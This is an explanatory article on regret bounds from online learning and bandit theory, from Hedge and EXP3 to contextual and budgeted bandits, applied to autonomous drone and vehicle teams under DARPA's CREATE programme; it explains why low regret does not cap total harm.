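# Regret bounds for autonomous teams acting without continuous human control

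## What regret means for a team of autonomous machines

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee about a system that learns by acting. It limits how much worse the system's decisions can perform than a stated alternative, such as repeating the best single action throughout. Regret bounds come from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies decisions made in sequence, where the results of each are available before the next. They matter to people who build teams of drones, ground vehicles or software agents, because these teams often act where nobody can approve each step, and some of their actions will cause unintended harm. People in this setting often use "regret" to mean the harm itself, which is a different quantity.

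### DARPA's CREATE programme

Both senses of "regret" appear in connection with a call for research that DARPA, the US military's agency for emerging technology, issued on 3 September 2019. The programme, Context Reasoning for Autonomous Teaming (CREATE), sought teams of machines that could form on their own, take on unplanned missions and keep working without central communication and control. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *CREATE research project seeks technologies for teaming artificial intelligence (AI) autonomous machines* (2019), the agency was interested in machines with tight limits on size, weight and power: aerial drones, underwater vehicles, unattended ground sensors and satellites. The first phase, a six-month feasibility study, would test the value of AI for machine teaming through simulation and quantitative analysis. An optional second phase, a year-long proof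 of concept, would show that the techniques could run on at least one such machine. An award for both phases was about $1 million.

Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches CREATE program* (2019) reprints the agency's case against the methods then in use. Some methods had one person direct many vehicles, or had the vehicles bid for tasks among themselves. These needed heavy communication and were brittle wherever it was poor. Swarms, whose members each react to their surroundings by simple rules, tended to be slow and inflexible. All of these methods relied on objectives or behaviours that designers had fixed in advance, so a team could do little with an unexpected mission. DARPA wanted each machine to reason from context instead. According to DARPA's *CREATE* page, the machine would draw on common knowledge of places and things, procedures from manuals and playbooks, and whatever it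 had learned from experience. The agency wrote in the solicitation that local decisions are "less informed and suboptimal", though fast and easy to scale.

DARPA wanted mechanisms inside the team that would make the desired mission outcome more likely and "bound the cost of unintended adverse action or 'regret'". Because that phrase includes no baseline, regret on a plain reading is the total harm from unintended actions.

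Kelsey Atherton, who covered the call for the defence technology news site C4ISRNET, linked the word to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards and penalties, and described regrets as negative rewards. That definition still treats regret as an absolute count. But Atherton also relayed an example from DARPA that implies a comparison, which is much closer to what a learning theorist means by regret. In the example, a mixed team of robots carries out surveillance of an area inefficiently and later works out better ways to do it. Nobody is harmed, but the team has done worse than it could have, and that judgement means nothing until someone specifies the alternative.

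DARPA also explained why it did not ask only for a list of prohibitions. In passages that C4ISRNET quotes, it granted that fully autonomous agents may take undesirable actions and that hard-coded safeguards might be one answer, but thought it "unlikely that commanders will anticipate all safeguards required" while leaving the team an interesting level of autonomy. A hard-coded safeguard might be a boundary that no vehicle may cross. With a contextual safeguard, a vehicle would infer from what it senses and knows that a field it may normally cross is full of people today. CREATE was to look for the right balance of the two. A bound on total cost is attractive because it would cover any harm that registers as a cost, while a prohibition covers only the harm its author foresaw. Part of the commanders' difficulty remains, since somebody must still decide beforehand what counts as a cost and how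 the machine will detect it.

Little has been published about the programme's results. Herd (2019), in *Perlis Leads Team that Wins $1M DARPA Award for AI Research*, reported one award, of $980,000 over 18 months, to Don Perlis, Justin Brody and Tim Clausner at the University of Maryland. DARPA's page now marks CREATE as complete but gives no results. *CREATE Context Reasoning for Autonomous Teaming*, an entry from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, contains only a synopsis, a link and the name of the project lead, Aaron Kofford. No final report or evaluation appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team built under CREATE bounded its regret in either sense. DARPA's interest has continued with DICE, a 2026 programme for collectives of AI agents that carry out long missions "while remaining under control", as NJIT's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled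 Emergence (DICE)* puts it.

### Regret in online learning

In online learning, time runs in rounds, numbered from 1 to $T$. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $a_t$ and then suffers a loss $\ell_t(a_t)$, a number between 0 and 1 that records how badly the action turned out. The comparator is the policy or fixed action against which the theorist judges the learner. In the basic definition it is the single action that would have cost least had the learner repeated it in every round. Regret after $T$ rounds is the learner's total loss minus the comparator's:

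$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \; - \; \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Suppose a drone must choose one of two routes on each of 10,000 sorties, and a sortie has a loss of 1 if it does any unintended damage and 0 if it does none. Always flying the northern route would have done damage on 200 sorties, and always flying the southern route on 900. The drone started without either figure, tried both routes, shifted towards the northern one and did damage on 300 sorties. Its regret is 300 − 200 = 100.

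Theorists can prove upper limits on $R_T$ under very weak assumptions. The losses need not follow any stable statistical pattern, and an opponent may even choose them to hurt the learner. Such limits are possible because regret measures only the difference between the learner's total loss and the comparator's. When the opponent makes every route dangerous, both totals rise, and their difference can stay small. The guarantee therefore holds even in a terrible environment, but it does not limit how much damage the drone will do there.

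Theorists usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. The average regret per round then goes to zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well per decision as the comparator. A typical bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If the bound is exactly $\sqrt{T}$, regret is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and at most 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

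How fast the bound grows depends on the feedback the learner gets. With full feedback, it learns after each round what loss every available action would have produced. An investor has something close to this, since newspapers also print the prices of shares the investor didn't buy. With bandit feedback, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), the learner observes only the loss of the action it took. Most machines in the field get this kind of feedback. A drone that flew north, for example, gets no information about what would have happened in the south. The learner must therefore sometimes take an action that looks worse in order to learn about it, and where the loss is harm, its designers have accepted the harm from this exploration in advance. With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, standard guarantees grow roughly as $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ under full feedback and $\sqrt{TK}$ under bandit feedback.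 For 16 actions and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 166 against 400.

### The choice of comparator

A fixed comparator is a poor standard when conditions change. Suppose the northern route is safe for the first 5,000 sorties and a drone flying it does damage on each of the next 5,000, while the southern route is the reverse. Flying either route throughout does damage 5,000 times. A drone that notices the change late and does damage 300 times in all has a regret of −4,700, which looks excellent. Tracking regret, also called dynamic regret, instead uses a comparator that may change its action from round to round. A comparator that switches routes at the right moment does no damage, so the drone's tracking regret is 300.

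No learner can keep up with the most demanding comparator, which may change its choice without restriction. If a fair coin decides before each sortie which of the two routes is dangerous, a comparator that always picks the safe one has a total loss of 0, while any learner has a loss of about 5,000 over 10,000 sorties. Bounds on tracking regret therefore require a limit on how often the comparator switches or how much the losses drift. The proof cannot show that this limit holds for a team facing "unexpected missions", because that depends on the conditions the team meets.

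Both comparators share a hidden assumption. To work out what another action would have cost, the definitions replace the learner's action in each round and leave everything else as it was. That is fair when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes the losses without regard to what the learner does. It breaks down when the learner's own past actions shape its later losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that the standard definition is inadequate in this case and proposed policy regret, which compares the learner with a fixed action on the losses that would have followed had the learner taken that action from the start. If $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the loss in round $t$ after the whole history of actions, policy regret is

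$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \; - \; \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a)$$

Standard regret and policy regret can rank the same two strategies in opposite order. For example, two vehicles might meet in a narrow passage 10,000 times, each choosing every time whether to yield or press on. The first vehicle loses 1 minute if both yield, 2 if both press on, 0 if only it presses on, and 3 if only it yields. The second vehicle yields at the first meeting and then copies the first vehicle's previous move. If the first vehicle always presses on, it loses 0 minutes at the first meeting and 2 at each of the other 9,999, for a total of 19,998. Its standard regret is zero, because it would have lost 29,998 minutes by always yielding against the moves the second vehicle actually made. Its policy regret is 9,998, because if it had always yielded, the second vehicle would have done the same and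 the total loss would have been 10,000. If the first vehicle always yields, its policy regret is zero, because the only other fixed action, always pressing on, would have lost more time. Its standard regret is 10,000, because the second vehicle yielded every time, and always pressing on against those moves would have lost no time.

Each machine in an autonomous team has teammates that learn from what it does, and an enemy who studies its patrols may learn from it too. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. A proof that every machine has low standard regret therefore does not show how well the team performs as a whole, which is what team regret measures.

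Policy regret is the better measure, but learners cannot always keep it low. Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adaptive adversary with unbounded memory. A small construction shows why. An opponent secretly draws one of ten actions at random. The first round is free. If the learner happens to open with the drawn action, every action costs 1 in every later round, and otherwise every action costs 0. Whatever its method, the learner opens badly one time in ten, so over 10,000 rounds it pays about 1,000 on average, and this figure grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A comparator that repeats any other action pays nothing. Standard regret is zero throughout, because after the first round all actions cost the same. (The learner's first mistake is also irreversible, a kind of harm that calls for different proofs.)

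Arora and colleagues showed how to convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear regret into one with sublinear policy regret, provided the adversary's memory covers only a limited number of rounds. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory and treats the block as a single round. Once the memory contains only the current action, the losses reflect repeated use of that action. The learner makes fewer separate decisions, so it learns more slowly. A $\sqrt{T}$ bound becomes a $T^{2/3}$ bound, which over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, is about 464 instead of 100.

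### From regret to total harm

Rearranging the definition of regret gives the link to what DARPA asked for:

**learner's total cost = comparator's total cost + regret**

If the loss in each round measures unintended harm, the team's total loss is its adverse-action cost, which equals the comparator's total loss plus the regret. A theorem can bound the regret. Over 10,000 decisions, the same regret bound of 100 allows an adverse-action cost of up to 300 if the comparator's total loss is 200, and up to 100 if it is zero.

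A team with low regret against a harmful comparator is still harmful. If the comparator policy damages 2,000 civilian vehicles, a team with zero regret against it also damages 2,000. Anyone who reads a regret bound as a safety claim needs a separate estimate of what the comparator would do, based on evidence about the place where the team will work.

Total harm can also grow without limit when regret is sublinear. The table uses a regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$ with two comparators, one harmless and one that does one unit of harm in 2% of its decisions.

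| Decisions | Regret bound | Most harm allowed, harmless comparator | Most harm allowed, 2% comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 (1% of decisions) | 300 (3%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 21,000 (2.1%) |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 (0.01%) | 2,010,000 (2.01%) |

The percentages fall, as the theory predicts, but the totals rise in every column. The percentage is enough to judge a system that picks advertising banners, but when a team can injure people, the total matters too. Capping that total over an unlimited working life requires both the comparator's total loss and the regret to stay bounded.

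If at least one of 16 actions never does harm, a learner that permanently drops each action the first time it does harm will do harm at most 15 times, however long it runs. This limit depends entirely on the assumption that a harmless action exists. Staying parked may be one, but a team that only stays parked can't carry out its mission.

That tension can lead designers to merge mission shortfall and harm into one score, in which case the identity bounds regret on the combined score rather than harm. Suppose a comparator has a mission shortfall of 500 and does no harm, for a total loss of 500. A learner with a shortfall of 200 and harm of 400 has a total loss of 600. Its regret is 100, which is within the bound despite the 400 units of harm. To bound harm, the designer has to count and limit it separately.

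An operator has to estimate a deployed team's regret by simulating the comparator or trying it elsewhere. The team's log may record 300 damaging sorties, but under bandit feedback it does not record how the comparator would have performed on those days. The same harm count could come from a poor learner in an easy environment or a good learner in a dangerous one.

The easiest way for a designer to lower the limit on total harm is often to choose a better comparator. Flying the best single route in all weather might cause damage on 200 of 10,000 sorties, while a rule that picks the route by the day's wind might cause damage on 20. With the same regret bound of 100, the limit on total harm drops from 300 to 120, provided that the learner can match that rule as closely as it matched the single route.

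## Proofs for a learner that chooses by context

A rule can use context, for example by picking a route according to the day's wind. Proofs that a learner can do nearly as well as such a rule build on an easier problem, in which the learner ignores context and has full feedback.

### Hedge, for a learner with full feedback

The standard algorithm for this easier problem is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It gives each of $N$ options a weight, starting at 1, and picks an option at random with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing all the losses, it shrinks each weight according to the loss. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the rule, which in the notation used here is

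$$p_t(i) = \frac{w_t(i)}{W_t}, \qquad w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_t(i)}$$

where $W_t$ is the sum of the weights and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how strongly a loss counts. With $\eta$ = 0.043, a loss of 1 cuts an option's weight by about 4%. An option that has done damage 100 times more often than another then has roughly one seventieth of its weight.

The proof follows the total weight $W_t$, which theorists call a potential. Losses to the learner push it down, while a single good option holds it up. In each round the total weight changes by a factor equal to the average of $e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$ under the learner's own probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities between 0 and 1, limits that average:

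$$\ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \;\le\; -\eta\, \bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

Here $\bar\ell_t$ is the learner's expected loss in round $t$. Let $L$ be the learner's total expected loss. Adding up all $T$ rounds, and starting from $W_1 = N$, gives

$$\ln W_{T+1} \;\le\; \ln N - \eta L + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}$$

The total weight is also at least as large as the weight of any one option $k$. That weight is $e^{-\eta L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the option's total loss, so $\ln W_{T+1} \ge -\eta L_k$. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\eta$ leaves

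$$L - L_k \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The left side is the learner's expected regret against option $k$, and $k$ can be the best option. A small learning rate makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to drop bad options. A large one inflates the second term, because the learner overreacts to single losses. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the terms equal and gives the bound

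$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, each term is about 54, so regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. Doubling the number of options to 20 raises the bound only to 122. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) begins with a proof that uses a cruder inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma and gives a bound of $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$, or 215 for 10 options.

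The argument holds wherever the losses come from, as long as they lie between 0 and 1 and nobody sets them after seeing the learner's random draw. The learner must randomize because an opponent who could predict its choice would assign the loss to that choice every time. A team running Hedge is therefore designed to sometimes act differently in identical situations.

Hedge does better when losses are independent random draws and one option is better on average than every other by at least $\Delta$. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) proves that regret then stays below $(4 \ln N + 25)/\Delta$ however long the algorithm runs. For 10 options and a gap of 0.1, that limit is 342. The general bound is lower than this over 10,000 rounds, but it rises to 1,073 over a million.

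### EXP3 and the price of bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, most of the losses in Hedge's update are missing. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dealt with this by replacing the missing losses with estimates. Their algorithm, EXP3, divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that action, and enters zero for every other action:

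$$\hat\ell_t(i) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if the learner took action } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the drone flies a route with probability 0.1 and the loss there is always 1, the estimate is 10 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1, the true loss. The learner then runs Hedge's update on the estimates.

The estimates can be far larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use an inequality that involves their squares instead. Weighted by the learner's probabilities, these squares average at most $K$, the number of actions. The second term of the bound grows from $\eta T/8$ to $\eta K T/2$, and with the best learning rate the expected regret is at most

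$$\sqrt{2TK \ln K}$$

For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 679, or 0.068 a round, more than six times the bound for Hedge. A factor of 2 comes from the cruder inequality, which would give Hedge a bound of 215. The remaining factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, arises because the learner doesn't observe how the other actions would have done.

The figure of 679 is for regret averaged over the algorithm's own random draws, so it may not hold for an operator who fields a team only once. When EXP3 takes an action it rarely chooses, the resulting estimate can change the weights sharply, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi conclude that very little can be proved about how close a single run stays to the average. A modified algorithm, EXP3.P, gives every action a minimum probability and biases the estimates slightly. With probability $1-\delta$, its regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{TK \ln(K/\delta)}$.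 For the same 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 4,280 at 99% confidence, though actual regret may be far lower.

### What no learner can guarantee

A better algorithm could shrink these constants, but it could not change how regret grows with time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that for any learner, some environment makes expected regret at least $\sqrt{TK}/20$, which is about 16 in the running example.

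In the hard environment, nine of ten routes do damage on half of all sorties, and the tenth does damage on 46.8%. Telling those rates apart takes on the order of 1,000 sorties per route, and the learner has only 10,000 to divide among the ten. If it never finds the better route, its regret is about 0.032 per sortie, or 316 in all. The rigorous version of the argument proves a regret of at least a twentieth of that.

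This rules out any promise that a bandit learner's total regret will stay below a fixed number in every environment, let alone shrink to zero. More computing power does not help, because the learner lacks observations. The result also holds without a malicious opponent, since the routes' outcomes in the example are random, like coin flips. Older statistical results give regret that grows only as $\ln T$. Auer and colleagues explain that these are compatible with the lower bound because they fix the environment first and then let $T$ grow, so any difference between routes eventually becomes detectable. The lower bound fixes $T$ first and then makes the difference between the routes too small to detect in that time.

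### EXP4: competing with a list of policies

The simplest way to use context is to run a separate copy of EXP3 for each situation. The comparator is then the best mapping from situations to actions, which is a much stronger benchmark. But each copy learns only from its own rounds, so with $S$ situations the bound becomes $\sqrt{2TSK \ln K}$. For 100 situations over 10,000 rounds, it is 6,786. Beyond about 217 situations, it exceeds 10,000, the most regret any learner can have over that many rounds.

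EXP4, which Auer and colleagues introduced alongside EXP3, needs a list of $N$ policies instead. Each policy looks at the situation and recommends an action. A policy could be a procedure from a playbook, one of the sources of knowledge that DARPA had in mind for CREATE. EXP4 keeps a weight for each policy, draws an action from their weighted recommendations, estimates the action's loss as EXP3 does, and charges that loss to every policy in proportion to how strongly it recommended the action. One flight north therefore yields information about all the policies that would have flown north. As a result, the number of policies enters the bound only through its logarithm:

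$$\sqrt{2TK \ln N}$$

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 1,175 when competing with 1,000 policies and at most 1,662 when competing with a million. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{TK \ln(N/K)}$, only slightly below what EXP4 achieves. In their hard case, the policies fall into about $K/2$ groups, each using its own pair of actions, and one policy in one group does slightly better than chance. The learner has to examine the groups one after another to find it.

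EXP4 assumes nothing about how losses or situations arise, except that losses are bounded. Its guarantee is relative to the best policy on the list it is given. Listing all $10^{100}$ possible mappings from 100 situations to 10 actions would remove the dependence on which policies are listed, but the bound would return to 6,786. A shorter list reduces the bound by using the designer's knowledge of which policies to include.

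### LinUCB and OFUL: learning a model of context

Linear methods replace the list of policies with a formula. Each available action has $d$ measured features; for a route, these might be its length, the wind along it, the visibility and the number of people nearby. The expected reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Harm counts as a negative reward. The machine can then use its experience on one route to help predict results on another it has never flown.

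LinUCB, from *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), scores each action by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$x^\top \hat\theta + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A^{-1} x}$$

Here $x$ holds the action's features, $\hat\theta$ the estimated coefficients, and $A$ a running record of the features of past choices. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The learner takes the action with the highest score.

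OFUL, from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári's *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, uses the same optimism with a more rigorous analysis. It maintains an ellipsoid of coefficient vectors that contains the true one with high probability, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward under the most favourable vector in it. As long as the true vector is inside, that prediction is at least the best action's true reward. The loss from a wrong choice is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about the chosen action, and each uncertain choice shrinks the ellipsoid. Summing the uncertainty over all rounds gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. According to the paper, several earlier analyses, including the one for LinUCB, overlooked that a learner's later actions depend on its earlier ones.

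With 4 features and 10,000 rounds, $d\sqrt{T}$ is 400. With constants and logarithms included, the theorem's bound is about 3,660 at 99% confidence when the noise level is 0.1 and the features and coefficients are vectors of length at most 1. For a learner choosing among a modest number of actions, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) proved a better upper bound in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithms, and a matching lower bound. But most early work assumed the features were fixed before the learner started, whereas a drone's options on the next leg depend on where it has already flown. OFUL's guarantee holds even when options depend on earlier choices. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) establishes, up to logarithms, how the best achievable regret in that case depends on the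 number of available actions.

The comparator in these theorems is much stronger than EXP4's, since it uses the true coefficients to choose the best action in every round. But the theorems assume that the formula is right, that its coefficients stay fixed, and that random noise is rarely far from zero.

### When the model of context is wrong

Reward is seldom exactly linear in a few measured features. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives the usual definition of an $\varepsilon$-misspecified model, which is one whose prediction of the mean reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available action in every round. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) surveys earlier results and reports that the best regret guarantees known for such models are of order $d\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$, and that a term of order $\varepsilon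 T$ is unavoidable. The table omits constants and logarithms and uses $d = 4$ features and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Rounds | Cost of learning, $d\sqrt{T}$ | Cost of the wrong model, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$ | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 0.104 |
| 100,000,000 | 40,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.1004 |

With more experience, the first part of the regret falls to almost nothing per round, but the second never falls. A drone whose model omits the number of people near a route will keep flying past them, however many sorties it makes. Richer models have the same problem. For general classes of reward functions, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also proves a bound with an extra term that grows in proportion to $T$.

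*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* shows that regret stays sublinear even with an inaccurate model, as long as the model's error on each action is small relative to how much worse that action is than the best one. The model therefore has to be accurate about good routes, but it can be badly wrong about terrible ones if it still ranks them as terrible.

### When the situation is new

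A linear model can extrapolate to a new combination of familiar features, but it has no relevant data when an action's features point in a direction that no earlier choice has covered. LinUCB's optimism favours such actions because it gives a larger bonus where uncertainty is greater. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a familiar route with an estimated reward of 0.8. After 99 flights its uncertainty bonus is 0.1, so it scores 0.9. A route of an entirely new kind has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 1, so it scores 1 and the drone flies it. This is sensible when a bad result affects only one round and improves later estimates, but it is much harder to defend when the uncertainty is about whether a crowd has gathered.

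New situations add especially large regret if the machine cannot update its model at once. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) studies a learner that receives its results in batches, as a drone might if it downloads them only at base. An adversary can fill each batch with situations unlike any the learner has seen. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{dT} + dB$, where $B$ is the size of the largest batch. With 4 features and 10,000 sorties, regret is about 4,200 with 10 updates and 400 with 200 updates, again ignoring constants. If the number of updates stays fixed, regret grows in proportion to $T$.

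*Taming the Monster Every Context* allows the mix of situations to shift, provided no situation's frequency exceeds a fixed multiple of its earlier frequency. A situation that never occurred before fails that condition, however rare it is now, which is a serious gap for DARPA's "unexpected missions."

### When conditions change

The model's coefficients may drift because an enemy changes tactics or a road surface wears out, and the learner then has to keep its tracking regret low. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) treats drift as a model error. Within a short block of rounds, the coefficients are nearly constant, so the learner can use a fixed model that is slightly wrong and start afresh at the next block. The block length has to balance wasting data against relying on stale data. If $P$ is the total distance that the coefficients move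 over $T$ rounds, this balance gives regret of order $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and the paper proves a lower bound that grows at the same rate in $P$ and $T$. For $P = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, this expression is about 464. If the coefficients keep moving by 0.001 a round, it becomes $0.1T$, so the regret is no longer sublinear.

Regret can be lower when only part of the model changes. *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) separates that part from the part that stays fixed. For example, the physics of flying in wind might stay fixed while the enemy's behaviour shifts. Given enough historical data on the fixed part, regret depends only on the number of changing dimensions. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) lets the loss coefficients change in every round, but it compares the learner with a single fixed policy, so it does not bound tracking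 regret.

When the rate of change is unknown, a learner has to look for it. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) describes the main approaches, which are to restart EXP3 at regular intervals or to use replay phases to detect that conditions have changed. Both keep the learner experimenting for as long as it operates, so the experiments continue to cause harm.

### Bounded losses and the need to explore

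All these guarantees require some restriction on how bad a single round can be. EXP3's bound grows in proportion to the range of possible losses, as Auer and colleagues point out. If a scratched fence counts as 1 and a crash into a crowd as 1,000, the bound of 679 becomes 679,000. OFUL allows unbounded noise, but it assumes that large deviations are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, and disasters are often more common than that. *Regret Bounds and Reinforcement Learning Exploration of EXP-based Algorithms* (2020) extends EXP3 and EXP4 to unbounded rewards, though its optimal regret bound holds only once $T$ is large enough.

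The original EXP3 reserves a share of its rounds for actions drawn uniformly at random, because otherwise it might abandon a good action after an unlucky start. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the prescribed share is 3.7%, or about 37 forced trials of each action, including the worst. A designer who knows that an action is intolerable can remove it from the options. If nobody knows, the algorithm will try it. The proof counts that trial as a loss of at most 1 and assumes that the learner can carry on in the next round, which is false if the first trial destroys the vehicle.

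## Proofs for a learner with a budget or a safety limit

EXP3 and LinUCB treat harm as an ordinary loss, so a designer who wants to limit harm has to write the limit into the problem the learner solves.

### Four ways to specify harm

The simplest method is a penalty, where the designer subtracts harm from mission gain at a fixed rate and the learner maximizes the result. Suppose a drone can deliver 1 relief parcel per sortie on a northern route without doing damage, or 3 on a southern route where it damages property on one sortie in ten. If the designer subtracts 10 parcels for each damaging sortie, the southern route scores 3 − 1 = 2 on average and the northern route scores 1. A learner with low regret will settle on the southern route and do damage about 1,000 times in 10,000 sorties. Raising the penalty to 25 parcels cuts the southern score to 0.5 and sends the drone north. But if the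 southern load later grows to 5 parcels, its score rises to 2.5 and the drone goes back, because a large enough mission gain outweighs any fixed penalty.

The designer can limit the team's total harm over the whole mission or its harm in each round. Another option is a baseline floor, which requires the team to do nearly as well at all times as a policy its operators already trust.

| Specification | Rule | Most harm the rule allows over $T$ rounds |
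|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximize gain minus $w$ × harm | No fixed limit |
| Limit on the total | Total harm at most $B$ | $B$ |
| Limit in every round | Harm at most $c$ in each round | $cT$ |
| Baseline floor | Total reward at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's | Depends on the baseline and on how the reward counts harm |

A learner that does not yet know which actions do harm cannot always follow these rules exactly, and the theorems differ in how much violation they allow.

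### Bandits with knapsacks

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) presents a general model of a learner with limited resources. In each round the learner picks an action, then observes the reward and how much of each resource the action used. Each resource has a budget, and play stops as soon as the learner exceeds any of these budgets. Time counts as a resource, and the model also fits fuel and ammunition. Rewards and resource use are random, but their distributions never change.

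Harm can be treated as a resource too. If operators allow 50 units of damage, the team stops once it has done more than 50. The model limits the use of any resource to 1 unit per round, so the total cannot pass 51. This absolute cap on adverse-action cost seems to match DARPA's wording. It holds only if the sensors register all harm immediately, no single action does more than 1 unit, and the team can stop without doing further harm. Drones in mid-air do not meet the last condition, though parked ground vehicles may.

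Under a cap, regret measures lost mission value, and the comparator has to change because a mix of actions can earn much more than any single action. Suppose a vehicle has three sensors, each with its own battery of 1,000 units, and each use of a sensor earns 1 unit of value and drains 1 unit from its battery. Using only one sensor earns 1,000, while rotating among all three earns 3,000. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best policy that knows all the distributions in advance and can react to the remaining supplies. Matching that policy is harder than finding one good action because the learner has to search over mixtures of actions, and each experiment uses up supplies it will need later.

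One of their algorithms does this by putting a price on each resource and updating the prices much as Hedge updates its weights, so a resource becomes expensive when the learner uses it quickly. In every round the learner takes the action with the most estimated reward per unit of estimated cost. Theorists call the method "primal-dual" because it solves for the actions and the prices together. Suppose one route earns 0.8 and uses 0.5 units of fuel and 0.1 of battery, while another earns 0.6 and uses 0.1 of fuel and 0.3 of battery. When both resources cost 0.5 per unit, the routes earn about 2.7 and 3 per unit of cost, so the learner takes the second. If the battery drains fast and the prices move to 0.2 for fuel and 0.8 for battery, the routes earn about 4.4 and 2.3, and the learner switches to the first. The prices act as penalties, but they rise as supplies run down, so a large mission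 gain cannot outweigh them indefinitely.

For $m$ actions, a smallest budget of $B$ and a comparator that earns $\mathrm{OPT}$, the expected regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{OPT}} + \mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{m/B}$$

up to logarithms. With 10 actions and both $B$ and $\mathrm{OPT}$ equal to 5,000, this is about 447, or 9% of what the comparator earns. With both equal to 500, it is 141, or 28%. If the scarce resource is harm and the operators allow only 5 units of it, the expression exceeds $\mathrm{OPT}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the mission. The cap on harm still holds. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches up to logarithms, so no better algorithm can remove this conflict in the worst case. A learner with a very small allowance of harm cannot afford the trials it needs to find out which actions are harmless.

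### Budgets against an adversary

This regret bound holds only when the distributions don't change over time. In *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the rewards and resource use, and found that regret minimization is "no longer feasible". They instead bounded the competitive ratio, the comparator's total reward divided by the learner's.

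*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a problem on which no algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 5/4. Suppose a drone has 5,000 units of fuel for 10,000 rounds, and each flight uses 1 unit. Each flight in the first half earns 0.5. In the second half, either every flight earns 0 or every flight earns 1, and the drone cannot tell which in advance. If later flights earn 0, the best fixed policy flies from the start and earns 2,500. If they earn 1, the best fixed policy flies in a random half of all rounds and earns 3,750. The drone's safest plan is to spend 4,000 units in the first half. It then earns either 2,000 or 3,000, which is 80% of the best fixed policy's reward in either case. Any other split gives a lower percentage in one of the two cases. The drone falls short by 500 or 750, and these shortfalls grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so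 regret cannot be sublinear.

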